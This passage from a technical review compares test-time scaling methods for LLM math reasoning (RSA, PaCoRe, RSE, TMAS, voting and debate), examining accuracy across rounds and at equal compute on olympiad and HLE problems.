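Real models do not always produce a correct solution from a subset that contains one. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 sets of four attempts at AIME and HMMT problems and had it aggregate each set once. As a control, the model tried the same problems again without seeing any attempts.

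| Correct attempts among the four | Aggregation | Fresh attempt | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

The accuracy of fresh attempts also changes between rows because the rows cover different mixes of problems. Aggregation scored far higher than voting when only one attempt was correct. When two or more were correct, voting scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. This may partly explain why RSA's lead over voting was larger on HMMT, where fewer of the first attempts were correct.

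When all four attempts were wrong, reading them reduced accuracy by 12 points compared with a fresh attempt. The model wrote about 1,700 tokens on average after reading them, compared with 8,300 for a fresh attempt. When it gave a wrong answer, that answer matched one of the four in 85% of cases on AIME and 89% on HMMT. Fresh attempts also matched one in 37% and 51% of cases, so not all of these matches were copies. Reading solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, so the harm does not come only from misleading ideas about the problem.

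The model recovered from four wrong attempts 15.5% of the time, so pass@N is not an absolute limit. But it solved these problems 28% of the time from scratch. If all sixteen attempts in an RSA population are wrong, the problem is probably harder, and recovery should be rarer. Farmanfarmaian also cut every attempt off at its first stated answer, so complete solutions might work better. The result for all-wrong sets depends on about 20 problems where aggregation and fresh attempts had different accuracies.

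*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tested the ceiling independently, using the same 4B model and a version of it that reasons at length. Over repeated rounds of aggregation, neither model's pass@1 exceeded the pass@4 of its first attempts. Making the first attempts more random left their pass@1 at about 66%, but raised the share of problems with at least one correct attempt from 81.0% to 81.7% and accuracy after aggregation from 74.1% to 75.2%. Both increases are in the expected direction but too small to be strong evidence.

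Swapping which model wrote the first attempts and which aggregated them had a much larger effect. *Squeeze Evolve* (Maheswaran, Lakhani and colleagues, 2026) paired a reasoning model with a weaker one without a reasoning phase, both with 4 billion parameters. On AIME 2025, accuracy was 88% when the reasoning model wrote the first attempts and the weaker one did all the aggregation, and 65% when the roles were reversed. The gap was smaller for a pair of larger models on HMMT, at 89% compared with 85%. The quality of the first attempts thus mattered more than the quality of the aggregator, as the pass@N account predicts. However, the test cannot separate the effect of pass@N from that of pass@1, because a stronger model's first attempts are usually better on both measures.

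### When pass@N falls

The ceiling stays in place only if the population keeps its correct solutions. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Venkatraman and colleagues found that pass@N fell by 6% to 8% over the rounds. Maheswaran and colleagues saw a similar decline and a loss of variety on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In both cases, aggregation made some solutions more common but discarded the only correct solutions to other problems.

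Aggregation can also spread a rare error. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) ran RSA for ten rounds on a programming test with populations of 8, 32 and 128. Accuracy rose with the number of rounds, but the largest population finished 6 points below the smallest after using about 16 times as much compute. On one problem, a few responses contained an attempted tool call instead of a program, and this mistake became more common with each round. A larger population is more likely to start with such responses. Removing weak attempts before aggregation allowed accuracy to improve with population size.

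Some models cannot aggregate solutions without further training. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a 4B model with only its initial training on text averaged 15.5% on four mathematics tests. Its accuracy fell in each of three rounds of aggregation, ending at 11.5%, although 25.7% of the problems had at least one correct solution among four first attempts. Greater width can raise the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, but this will not improve the accuracy of a model that cannot recognise good solutions.

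### PaCoRe and the context window

A correct solution would spread fastest if every new attempt could draw on the whole population. Long solutions make this difficult because a model's context window limits how much text it can read and write in one call. *PaCoRe* (Parallel Coordinated Reasoning; Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets around this limit by passing on only the conclusion of each solution.

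In each round, the model writes several attempts in parallel. A program keeps the final conclusion of each attempt and discards the reasoning before it. In the next round, every attempt starts from the problem and all of these conclusions. The last round has only one attempt, which gives the answer. The total number of tokens across all attempts can therefore far exceed the context window, as long as the problem, the conclusions from the previous round and one new attempt fit inside it. However, a useful step in the discarded reasoning is lost unless it also appears in the conclusion.

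Hu and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model that they had trained to combine such messages. The low budget uses 4 first attempts and 1 final attempt, the medium budget uses 16 and 1, and the high budget uses 32 first attempts, then 4, then 1. The 32 first attempts at an HMMT problem use about 48,000 tokens each, or about 1.5 million in total, compared with a limit of 131,072 for a single response. The table gives accuracy, with average tokens per problem in brackets.

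| Budget | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | Apex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 75.4% (48,000) | 64.6% (56,000) | 0.0% (65,000) |
| Low | 88.1% (243,000) | 76.1% (306,000) | 0.7% (362,000) |
| Medium | 92.9% (869,000) | 77.3% (1.08 million) | 1.4% (1.28 million) |
| High | 94.5% (1.80 million) | 78.4% (2.26 million) | 2.3% (2.68 million) |

The single attempts came from the model before it was trained in aggregation, so the first step in the table combines the effects of training and extra compute. On HMMT, going from the low to the medium budget added 4.8 points, and going from medium to high added 1.6. Little room for improvement remained, since 94.5% is equivalent to missing fewer than two of the 30 problems.

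IMO-AnswerBench is more informative about a plateau, because it has 400 problems and the model still missed more than a fifth of them. Most of the gain came by the low budget, and using more than seven times as many tokens after that added only 2.3 points. The curve had nearly flattened, but accuracy still rose by about a point per doubling of the budget between medium and high. On Apex, a set so hard that GPT-5 scored 1.0%, the extra compute raised accuracy from zero to 2.3%.

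Majority voting flattened at a lower level. Its accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench rose from 69.7% with 4 attempts to 72.1% with 16, but reached only 73.0% with 256 attempts and 14.5 million tokens. On HMMT, accuracy peaked at 85.9% with 16 attempts and was 84.7% with 256. The votes came from the model before it was trained in aggregation, so part of PaCoRe's advantage may be due to training.

The high budget has twice as many first attempts as the medium one and also an extra round, so either width or depth could account for the gain. Hu and colleagues made a more direct comparison on HMMT, where parallel attempts followed by a single synthesis outperformed the same number of attempts in sequence. When they passed along full attempts instead of conclusions, accuracy declined as compute increased. They also tried two, four and eight attempts in the second round of the high budget, which gave 94.0%,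 94.6% and 94.0%. These differences amount to less than a fifth of a problem.

### From small tests to olympiad problems

On a 30-problem test, each problem is worth 3.3 points. RSA's lead over voting is about one and a half problems on AIME and just under four on HMMT. Its gain over a single attempt is nearly nine problems on AIME and six on HMMT, so there is better evidence that RSA improves on a single attempt than that it beats voting. Averaging over four runs does not remove the noise from the choice of problems.

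Stronger models can score so high on these tests that it is even harder to tell whether RSA has reached its limit or the tests have too few difficult problems to show further gains. Maheswaran and colleagues ran RSA on GPT-5 mini and got 94.2% on AIME and 93.3% on HMMT, at about 90 cents per problem. They estimate that RSA can generate 500 to 700 times as many tokens as a single answer.

AIME problems are also easier than olympiad problems, so a population needs less width to solve them. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved 44% of its AIME problems on an average attempt, so sixteen attempts often included several correct ones. If a model has a 1% chance of solving an olympiad problem, sixteen attempts have only a 15% chance of including a correct solution, and a 50% chance would take 69 attempts. RSA could still work on such problems, but it would start from a much lower pass@N or need a much wider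 first round.

Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, ran RSA on all 400 problems of IMO-AnswerBench, using five rounds of twelve attempts. They looked for attractors, sets of answers that a run rarely leaves once it reaches them. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model, 89% of runs reached an attractor within the first four rounds, compared with 61% and 69% for two weaker models. An attractor can be a correct answer, so a high rate is not necessarily bad, but a run that settles on wrong answers gains little from more rounds.

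Rance and colleagues also counted the problems for which a correct answer appeared at any point in a run. Across three benchmarks and three refinement methods, including RSA, GPT-OSS-120B alone did not consistently find correct answers to more problems than 60 independent attempts from a mixture of all three models. The RSA runs also made 60 attempts in total. When the refinement methods used the same mixture, choosing a model at random for each call, they found correct answers to 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than the independent attempts did. However, a simple mixture was also more likely to abandon correct answers, which lowered its final accuracy. Rance and colleagues therefore combined mixing with a gradual shift towards the strongest model, which raised RSA's accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench by 2.2 points over using that model alone. A population that draws on several models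 can therefore exceed the ceiling reached with one.

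## Twenty rounds with five methods on the same models

The experiments with RSA and PaCoRe used different models, tests and numbers of attempts, so we cannot tell from them which method gains more from extra rounds. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues published a comparison of five methods, each run for twenty rounds on the same problems with the same two models, and reported the accuracy after every round. One of the five is their own system, TMAS, a verify-refine loop in which the solvers share two kinds of notes.

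### How TMAS works

TMAS has five agents, all running on one backbone model. A round goes as follows.

1. The solver writes eight attempts in parallel.
2. The verifier checks each attempt eight times. Every check produces a written evaluation and a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. The summariser condenses the eight evaluations of each attempt into one short report.
4. The first memory keeper reads all the attempts and reports, then updates a bank of partial results that the verifier confirmed and specific errors to avoid. An entry might record that *n* must be even, or warn that squaring both sides at a certain step introduces false solutions.
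5. The second memory keeper updates a list of the general strategies that the attempts used, such as induction or generating functions.

In the next round, each attempt has an 80% chance of being a refinement, in which case the solver receives the problem, the eight latest attempts with their reports, and the bank. Otherwise it is an exploration, and the solver receives only the problem and the list of strategies, with instructions to try something different. A round has 1.6 explorations on average, and about one round in six has none.

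The solver sees full attempts only from the previous round, so an idea from round 2 can reach round 10 only if later attempts repeat it or the bank records it. The first memory keeper can rewrite or delete entries and aims for 20 to 35, while the strategy list only grows. The solver is instructed to use the bank's partial results as premises without proving them again, which saves work but means a false entry can affect every refinement in the next round.

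The exploration rule is meant to keep refinement runs from settling early into attractors. Rance and colleagues also compared pairs of runs on the same problem after both had settled. In 15.4% of pairs, one run had only wrong answers while the other had found a correct one, so the method could have solved the problem. But TMAS has no answer key, so its list of strategies to avoid includes the ones that worked. The solver still uses one attempt in five to look for another approach, even on a problem it has learned to solve reliably.

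### RSE and the simpler methods

*Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduced Recycling Search Experience (RSE), which also keeps a shared bank. After each attempt, the model rereads the work and extracts the conclusions it considers proven, along with any errors and dead ends. A program leaves out entries that closely resemble others in the bank. In the next round, the model starts every attempt from the problem and the bank, without the earlier attempts. RSE has no separate verifier, and the solver is instructed to treat stored conclusions as hypotheses.

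A simple model shows why a bank might help. Suppose that a solution needs *L* intermediate results and that each attempt has a probability *p* of finding any one of them, independently of the others. Separate attempts succeed only if a single attempt finds all *L* results. Attempts that share a bank succeed if each result appears at least once among them. For *N* attempts, the probabilities are

$$P_{\text{separate}} = 1-(1-p^L)^N, \qquad P_{\text{shared}} = \left(1-(1-p)^N\right)^L.$$

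If a solution needs five results and each attempt has a 30% chance of finding each one, eight separate attempts produce a solution 2% of the time, and eight attempts that share a bank of results produce one 74% of the time. This calculation assumes that every entry in the bank is true and that the solver makes full use of it.

Real banks contain false entries. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check RSE's entries for problems from the 2024 HMMT, and it judged 81% of them valid. One round with this bank raised the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy from 57.4% to 71.9%, compared with 73.8% for a bank with only valid entries. Most of the benefit disappeared when more entries were invalid, with accuracy falling to 63.5% when 40% were invalid and 59.5% when 60% were.

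The other three methods keep no notes. In self-refinement, each of eight chains revises its own last solution. The verify-refine baseline adds a verifier's report to each chain, but the chains still do not share their work. PaCoRe passes on conclusions as before, with eight attempts per round. Wu and colleagues ran it on the ordinary Qwen3 models, so its results are for the procedure without the reinforcement learning that Hu and colleagues consider essential to the method.

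### Two sets of hard problems

The first test is the subset of 50 hard IMO-AnswerBench problems. The smaller of the two models, Qwen3-4B, is at a particular disadvantage because the problems were chosen from those it had failed. If any of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong, this filter would tend to keep those problems, and more rounds could not raise the score on them.

The second test has 100 mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. Wang and colleagues had assembled this set for RSE. They ran the 30B model 128 times on each of 976 problems and kept those it solved in at most half of its attempts. They then sorted these into ten levels of difficulty and drew ten at random from each. The set therefore covers a wider range of difficulty than the olympiad set and includes some problems that the 30B model solves almost half the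 time.

A separate model, DeepSeek-V3.2, compared each answer with the reference answer four times. The score for a round is its pass@1. In use, TMAS returns the attempt with the highest verifier score, but the published curves do not measure how good that choice is. Each method appears to have had only one run on the olympiad set. Every score is a multiple of 0.0625 percentage points, which is consistent with one run of eight attempts at each of 50 problems and four judgments per attempt.

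### The ranking changes between rounds

The table shows accuracy on the 50 olympiad problems with the 30B model.

| Round | Self-refinement | Verify-refine | PaCoRe | RSE | TMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 8.2% | 11.6% | 10.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 10.6% | 26.6% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 16.3% | 29.3% | 25.4% | 28.6% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 19.4% | 29.7% | 33.0% | 32.6% |
| 8 | 18.1% | 23.1% | 30.1% | 35.0% | 33.9% |
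| 11 | 18.9% | 25.8% | 30.3% | 35.3% | 37.8% |
| 15 | 21.8% | 29.5% | 29.3% | 37.3% | 36.8% |
| 19 | 24.2% | 31.1% | 30.3% | 38.0% | 40.5% |

PaCoRe led through round 3 and then stopped improving, so a three-round comparison would have ranked it above the two methods that later beat it by about 8 and 10 points. The verify-refine baseline was 16 points behind PaCoRe in round 1, but passed it in round 15 and finished slightly ahead. The methods also use very different amounts of compute per round, so comparing their accuracy after the same number of rounds doesn't show which is most efficient.

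A majority vote over 64 separate attempts scored 24.0%. PaCoRe passed this score in its first round, while the verify-refine baseline took nine rounds and self-refinement took nineteen. The refinement methods' scores are averages over single attempts, so a majority vote over the last round's answers might have raised them.

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for PaCoRe's early plateau, based on running the same 30B model with 32 attempts per round. The average length of the model's reasoning fell from 23,300 tokens in round 0 to 1,900 in round 3, and words such as "reference", "verify" and "check" came to dominate it. The model was mostly checking earlier conclusions instead of solving the problem again. Its answers also became less varied, with their entropy, which is zero when all answers agree, falling from 1.33 to 0.06. Once nearly all the attempts agree, a method that passes on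 only conclusions has little left to correct. With RSE, the reasoning was still 8,400 tokens long after three rounds and the entropy was 0.33. Farmanfarmaian also saw reasoning get shorter when a smaller model read four earlier attempts.

RSE and TMAS are much harder to rank. TMAS finished 2.5 points ahead, but RSE led in seven of the fifteen rounds from round 5 to round 19. Over those fifteen rounds, TMAS averaged 36.6% and RSE 36.1%. The main results table in the TMAS paper gives six rounds, which include none of the seven that RSE led, but the appendix has the full results.

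Differences of this size can easily arise by chance. In round 0 the methods have no earlier attempts or notes to use, yet their scores ranged from 8.2% to 11.6%. Later rounds can vary even more from run to run. If one attempt finds the key idea for a problem and the other seven then use it, the problem goes from 0 to 8 correct attempts and the score for 50 problems rises by 2 points. The final difference between TMAS and RSE is only slightly larger than that.

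### Results on the other set and the smaller model

Wu and colleagues ran the same five methods on the problems from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and repeated both tests with the 4B model. The table gives the accuracy in rounds 1, 11 and 19.

| Method | HLE, 30B model | Olympiad, 4B model | HLE, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-refinement | 20.3%, 26.2%, 27.1% | 5.5%, 9.3%, 8.9% | 12.1%, 13.5%, 13.4% |
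| Verify-refine | 18.8%, 29.3%, 30.4% | 6.0%, 9.7%, 12.6% | 11.5%, 12.6%, 14.4% |
| PaCoRe | 27.4%, 33.2%, 32.8% | 7.6%, 10.2%, 10.9% | 16.1%, 16.5%, 16.5% |
| RSE | 21.3%, 30.0%, 31.8% | 11.4%, 12.9%, 16.2% | 16.1%, 14.5%, 15.5% |
| TMAS | 25.1%, 33.7%, 35.4% | 6.6%, 14.4%, 17.1% | 15.8%, 17.2%, 17.4% |

TMAS finished first in all four settings. Each lead was small, but the consistency is some evidence of a real advantage. The clearest case is the HLE set with the 30B model, where TMAS led in every round from round 3 onward. But TMAS started ahead of the verify-refine baseline there, with 20.7% against 16.8% in round 0. Over the following rounds, TMAS gained 14.7 points and the baseline gained 13.6, so most of the final gap between them was already present at the start.

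RSE finished 8 points ahead of PaCoRe on the olympiad problems but a point behind it on the HLE problems. In the original RSE experiments, Wang and colleagues found RSE ahead on the same 100 HLE problems with the same 30B model. After three rounds of refinement, they measured 44.8% for RSE and 40.7% for PaCoRe, averaged over eight runs. Wu and colleagues measured 23.3% for RSE and 32.0% for PaCoRe after the same number of rounds.

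Wang and colleagues generated 32 attempts per round and limited responses to 38,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues allowed 128,000 tokens and made the model's choice of words more random, and their scores are consistent with eight attempts per round. The number of attempts probably does not explain the whole difference in RSE's scores, because RSE lost less than 3 points on each of two HMMT sets when Wang and colleagues cut the attempts from 32 to 16. Self-refinement, which does not share information between attempts, had much closer scores in the two studies, at 26.2% and 23.8%. RSE may therefore be a stronger method than its curve in the TMAS comparison suggests.

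### How long the gains last

Wu and colleagues conclude that TMAS keeps benefiting from extra rounds while other methods slow down or stop improving. On the olympiad problems with the 30B model, however, TMAS gained 26.9 of its 29.6 points by round 11. It gained the other 2.7 between rounds 11 and 19, the same as RSE gained in that period. Self-refinement and the verify-refine baseline each gained about 5 points over those rounds, from much lower starting scores, and only PaCoRe had clearly stopped improving.

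TMAS's accuracy was also uneven in the later rounds, averaging 36.8% over rounds 9 to 16, with no clear upward trend, and then 40.4% over the last three. Accuracy may have started rising again, or one or two problems may have raised it temporarily. Three rounds from a single run are too few to tell, particularly because each round builds on the one before it. On the HLE problems, TMAS reached 33.0% by round 3 and gained 2.4 points over the next sixteen rounds.

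The evidence for sustained gains is even weaker with the 4B model. Without additional training, TMAS scored 17.06% on the olympiad problems in both round 7 and round 19, after dropping to 14.4% in between. On the HLE problems, it gained only 1.6 points between rounds 1 and 19. RSE and the verify-refine baseline improved more than TMAS in the later olympiad rounds, but neither caught up with it.

The smaller model's lower plateau fits the pass@N account of aggregation, because the smaller model produces fewer correct attempts for the others to build on. It may also be worse at judging which partial results are correct and worth keeping. Wu and colleagues found that the 4B verifier gave higher average scores on olympiad problems that the solver never solved than on those it solved at least once.

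### How one correct attempt spread

The earlier tiling problem from the HLE set shows how the bank can help. The task is to count the ways to cover a 2 × 4 board with 2 × 1, 2 × 2 and 2 × 4 tiles. Let *T*(*n*) be the number of ways to cover a board with *n* columns. The left edge can be covered in four ways.

- One upright 2 × 1 tile covers the first column, leaving *T*(*n* − 1) ways to cover the rest.
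- Two 2 × 1 tiles lie on their sides, one above the other, and cover the first two columns. This leaves *T*(*n* − 2) ways.
- A 2 × 2 tile covers the same two columns, again leaving *T*(*n* − 2) ways.
- A 2 × 4 tile covers the first four columns, leaving *T*(*n* − 4) ways.

Adding these gives

$$T(n)=T(n-1)+2T(n-2)+T(n-4).$$

An empty board counts as covered in one way, so *T*(0) = 1, and *T*(1) is also 1. The formula then gives *T*(2) = 3, *T*(3) = 5 and *T*(4) = 5 + 6 + 1 = 12.

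Most early attempts assumed that a 2 × 1 tile had to stand upright, which gave *T*(2) = 2, *T*(3) = 3 and *T*(4) = 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. In round 5, one attempt also allowed the tile to lie on its side and got 12. The memory keeper stored the values *T*(2) = 3 and *T*(3) = 5, a list of the three coverings for *T*(2), the correct formula, and a warning against assuming that the tiles stand upright.

| Round | Correct attempts with the bank | Correct attempts without it |
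|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 1 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 5 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 10 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 11 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 15 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 19 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The eighth attempt kept hitting the length limit before giving an answer. In the run without the bank, repeated refinement entrenched the mistake. Solutions had at first only assumed that placing the tile horizontally was invalid, but by round 19 one stated it as a rule.

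The two runs differed in luck as well as in memory. The run without the bank had no correct attempt to spread in the rounds listed. If each attempt had a 2% chance of including the horizontal placement, none of the 56 attempts in these rounds would include it about a third of the time. A cleaner test would give both versions the same correct attempt in round 5 and compare how far it spread.

The example also suits a shared bank unusually well, because the error comes from misreading the rules and one sentence can correct it. On an olympiad problem that needs a new construction, a warning about one false step may be much less useful. The bank also depends on the verifier accepting the lone correct attempt when most of the others agree on a different answer. If the verifier had confirmed *T*(2) = 2, the bank could have spread that error along with an instruction not to prove it again.

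### Removing parts of TMAS

Wu and colleagues also ran TMAS without some of its parts. The table shows the 30B model's results on the olympiad problems, and the last column is for a version with neither the bank nor the strategy list.

| Round | Full TMAS | No strategy list | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| 1 | 22.1% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 28.6% | 24.9% | 21.4% |
| 7 | 33.7% | 29.6% | 29.5% |
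| 11 | 37.8% | 35.8% | 33.2% |

In round 11, the full TMAS system was 4.7 points ahead of the version with no memory, which still did much better than the verify-refine baseline's 25.8%. About 60% of TMAS's lead over the baseline in that round therefore does not depend on its memories. Solvers in the no-memory version receive all eight earlier attempts, each with a summary of eight checks, while a baseline chain receives only its own work.

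The role of the strategy list is less clear. Wu and colleagues conclude that it helps mainly in the early rounds, because the version without it starts slowly. But the list is empty in round 0, so removing it should make no difference there, yet the full system was already 4.6 points ahead. Chance or some other difference between the runs must explain that gap. From round 0 to round 11, the version without the list gained 29.4 points and the full system gained 26.9. In the first two rounds of refinement, removing only the list gave worse results than removing both memories, which is hard to explain if the list is what helps early on.

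Wu and colleagues report weaker gains in later rounds for the version that kept the list but had no bank. This fits the tiling example, where a correction took several rounds to spread. In the original RSE experiments, either type of bank entry alone gave nearly the full benefit of using both. After three rounds on the 2024 HMMT problems, the 30B model scored 73.2% with only the proven conclusions, 73.9% with only the errors and dead ends, and 74.4% with both, compared with 57.4% for a single attempt.

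Wu and colleagues varied the chance of exploration, the number of checks per attempt and the number of attempts per round. A 20% chance of exploration gave the best final accuracy, ahead of both no exploration and exploration in every attempt. When they varied the checking, removing the verifier gave the worst results, but sixteen checks per attempt were slightly worse than eight on both sets. Twelve attempts per round were no better than eight on the olympiad problems. One possible reason is that extra reports and attempts give the solver more to read without adding much new information.

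These tests support the view that some checking and some exploration help. They are weaker evidence that eight checks and eight attempts are the best numbers, because small differences between single runs could determine the ranking. TMAS also used the best-scoring settings in the main comparison, on the same problems. If these results influenced the choice of settings, TMAS had an advantage over methods that ran with their standard settings.

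### The full benchmark and easier contests

On all 400 problems of IMO-AnswerBench, TMAS raised the 30B model's accuracy from 64.9% to 77.2%, which is equivalent to solving 49 more problems and far more than chance would explain. If the 50 hard problems contributed as much as they did in the main experiment, they account for about 15 of the 49, and accuracy on the other 350 rose from about 73% to 82%. The improvement therefore extends beyond the problems that a small model almost never solves.

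Wu and colleagues did not run the competing methods on the full benchmark, so this result cannot show how much of the gain is specific to TMAS. Hu and colleagues' trained PaCoRe model had reached 78.4% from a similar starting point. In 2025, Luong and colleagues reported 80.0% for a version of Gemini Deep Think that had reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO.

On AIME 2026 and the November 2025 HMMT, the 30B model already solved most problems in a single attempt. After twelve rounds, the differences between the methods were very small.

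## Comparing methods at equal compute

After twenty rounds on the 50 olympiad problems, TMAS was 16 points ahead of self-refinement, but it had made almost ten times as many model calls. A graph of accuracy against rounds does not show that difference. Plotting accuracy against calls, tokens, dollars or waiting time instead stretches each method's curve by a different factor, so a method that leads on one axis can trail on another.

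### Calls, tokens, dollars and time

Suppose a model reads four earlier solutions of 8,000 tokens each and writes a new one of the same length. This aggregation step uses one call and 8,000 output tokens, the same as a fresh attempt, but it uses five times as many tokens in total (40,000 instead of 8,000). If an output token is five times as expensive as an input token, the aggregation step costs 1.8 times as much in dollars.

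Comparing machine time gives another ratio, because a model reads its input tokens together but writes its output one token at a time. For each output step, the hardware must move all of the model's weights from memory to the processors. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates run times on this basis, assuming a 70-billion-parameter model that runs on eight A100 chips and handles 16 requests at once. Its formulas give about 0.18 milliseconds per output token and 0.014 milliseconds per input token for each request. At these rates, reading the four solutions makes the call only about a third longer.

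Waiting time also depends on which calls can run in parallel. With enough hardware, a vote over 64 attempts takes as long as the slowest attempt, while 64 successive refinements take the sum of their individual times. A user would therefore wait much longer for the refined answer, even if both methods use the same number of tokens.

### The twenty-round comparison in calls

A full TMAS round takes 82 model calls: 8 to write solutions, 64 to check them, 8 to summarize and 2 to update memory. If rounds are numbered from 0, the attempts of round *t* require *t* full rounds and 8 more solver calls, or 82*t* + 8 calls in total. Self-refinement takes 8(*t* + 1) calls. PaCoRe takes the same number because a program, rather than a model, extracts the conclusions passed between rounds. The verify-refine baseline adds one call per attempt to check it, and RSE adds one per attempt to extract entries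 for its bank, so both take 16*t* + 8.

These formulas are recalculated from the algorithm and settings that Wu and colleagues published, and are not results from their paper. The table compares the five methods at 160 to 172 calls per problem, based on these formulas.

| Method | Round | Calls | Olympiad, 30B | HLE, 30B | Olympiad, 4B | HLE, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-refinement | 19 | 160 | 24.2% | 27.1% | 8.9% | 13.4% |
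| Verify-refine | 10 | 168 | 24.4% | 28.2% | 10.4% | 12.4% |
| PaCoRe | 19 | 160 | 30.3% | 32.8% | 10.9% | 16.5% |
| RSE | 10 | 168 | 36.2% | 28.7% | 11.1% | 13.6% |
| TMAS | 2 | 172 | 25.9% | 27.0% | 10.3% | 16.3% |

TMAS scored highest in all four settings after twenty rounds, but it doesn't lead in any of them at this budget. RSE leads on the olympiad problems and PaCoRe on the HLE problems, although the leads with the 4B model are tiny. On the olympiad problems with the 30B model, PaCoRe reached 29.3% after 32 calls, and TMAS first passed that score after 336. TMAS used 1,566 calls to reach its final 40.5%, about five times as many as RSE used to reach 38.0%. We don't know what RSE would score with 1,566 calls, because its run stopped at 312.

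The call count for PaCoRe depends on the meaning of one of its settings. In the code released by Hu and colleagues, one setting lists the number of responses in each round. Wu and colleagues set both this and a second parameter, the number of completions, to 8. The table's count is based on 8 calls per round in total. If the second parameter instead means eight separate runs, each with eight attempts per round, then reaching round *t* takes 64*t* + 8 calls. PaCoRe would then score 26.5% at 136 calls and 29.3% at 200, still slightly better than TMAS near this budget. The count for self-refinement is based on the model criticising and rewriting a solution in a single call. If each step took a separate call, self-refinement would reach only round 10 and score 18.2%.

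Calls also differ in length. If a check is a quarter as long as an attempt, and the summaries and memory updates are negligible, a full TMAS round uses as much compute as 24 solver calls. The budget then covers TMAS through round 6, where it scored 33.3%, ahead of PaCoRe. But PaCoRe's calls also become shorter. If they shrink as they did in the earlier experiment, from 23,300 tokens in round 0 to 1,900 in round 3, then rounds 4 to 19 together use about 1.3 times as many output tokens as round 0. Ranking the methods by tokens would require the measured length of every call.

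TMAS compares better with the other methods on waiting time than on number of calls, provided there is enough hardware to run its 64 checks in parallel. A full round then takes four steps: solving, checking, summarising and updating the memories. After about 20 steps, TMAS has reached 32.6% at round 5, while PaCoRe has reached 30.3% at round 19. RSE, which takes two steps per round, is ahead of both at 36.2%.

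This comparison does not rule out TMAS as a design for small budgets, because Wu and colleagues chose its settings for twenty rounds. With one check per attempt instead of eight, a full round would take 26 calls, and the same budget of 164 calls would reach round 6. The accuracy of that version at that budget is unknown.

### The average attempt and the selected answer

These scores are averages over the eight attempts in a round, but a user needs one answer. Suppose a model gets 60% of its attempts right on four of ten problems and 10% right on the other six, where one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Its average accuracy is 30%, but a vote over many attempts gets four problems right and scores 40%. If a refinement loop only makes every attempt give the most common answer, average accuracy rises to 40%, but the voted answers don't change.

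Voting could therefore have produced the same gain in average accuracy. Wu and colleagues included a vote over 64 separate attempts, which can be compared with self-refinement and PaCoRe at round 7, when each has also made 64 calls.

| Method at 64 calls | Olympiad, 30B | HLE, 30B | Olympiad, 4B | HLE, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 24.0% | 30.3% | 6.0% | 15.4% |
| Self-refinement, average attempt | 16.5% | 25.4% | 7.8% | 13.7% |
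| PaCoRe, average attempt | 30.5% | 32.6% | 10.9% | 16.3% |

PaCoRe beats voting in all four settings, although by only one to two points on HLE. Self-refinement loses to voting in three and wins only on problems that Wu and colleagues selected because the 4B model almost never solved them. That selection puts voting at a special disadvantage. A vote over the last round's answers might help self-refinement, but it would help PaCoRe less if nearly all of its attempts already agree.

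Selecting an answer can also require extra compute. TMAS selects its answer using the verifier scores from the last round's 64 checks, so returning an answer after round 2 takes 236 calls, not 172.

### Debate and voting with the same number of answers

In the usual form of debate, each agent reads all the answers and reasoning from the previous round before writing a new answer, and a majority vote after the last round decides the result. Choi and colleagues found that debate scored lower on average than a vote over its first-round answers, despite using several times as many model calls.

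In *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025) allowed each method at most 16 answers per problem. Voting used 16 separate attempts, and self-refinement used 16 rounds. Debate used two agents for eight rounds, four agents for four rounds, or eight agents for two rounds. They tested the methods on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems of varying difficulty, and on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. Scores for the Qwen2.5 models are averages over three runs, while scores for the GPT-4o models come from a single run.

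| Model | MATH500: vote | MATH500: debate, 8 × 2 | AIME: vote | AIME: self-refinement | AIME: debate, 2 × 8 | AIME: debate, 4 × 4 | AIME: debate, 8 × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.1% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1% | 72.0% | 8.9% | 7.8% | 8.3% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 80.2% | 15.6% | 11.1% | 11.7% | 14.4% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.1% | 82.3% | 20.6% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
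| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4% | 78.8% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 79.2% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

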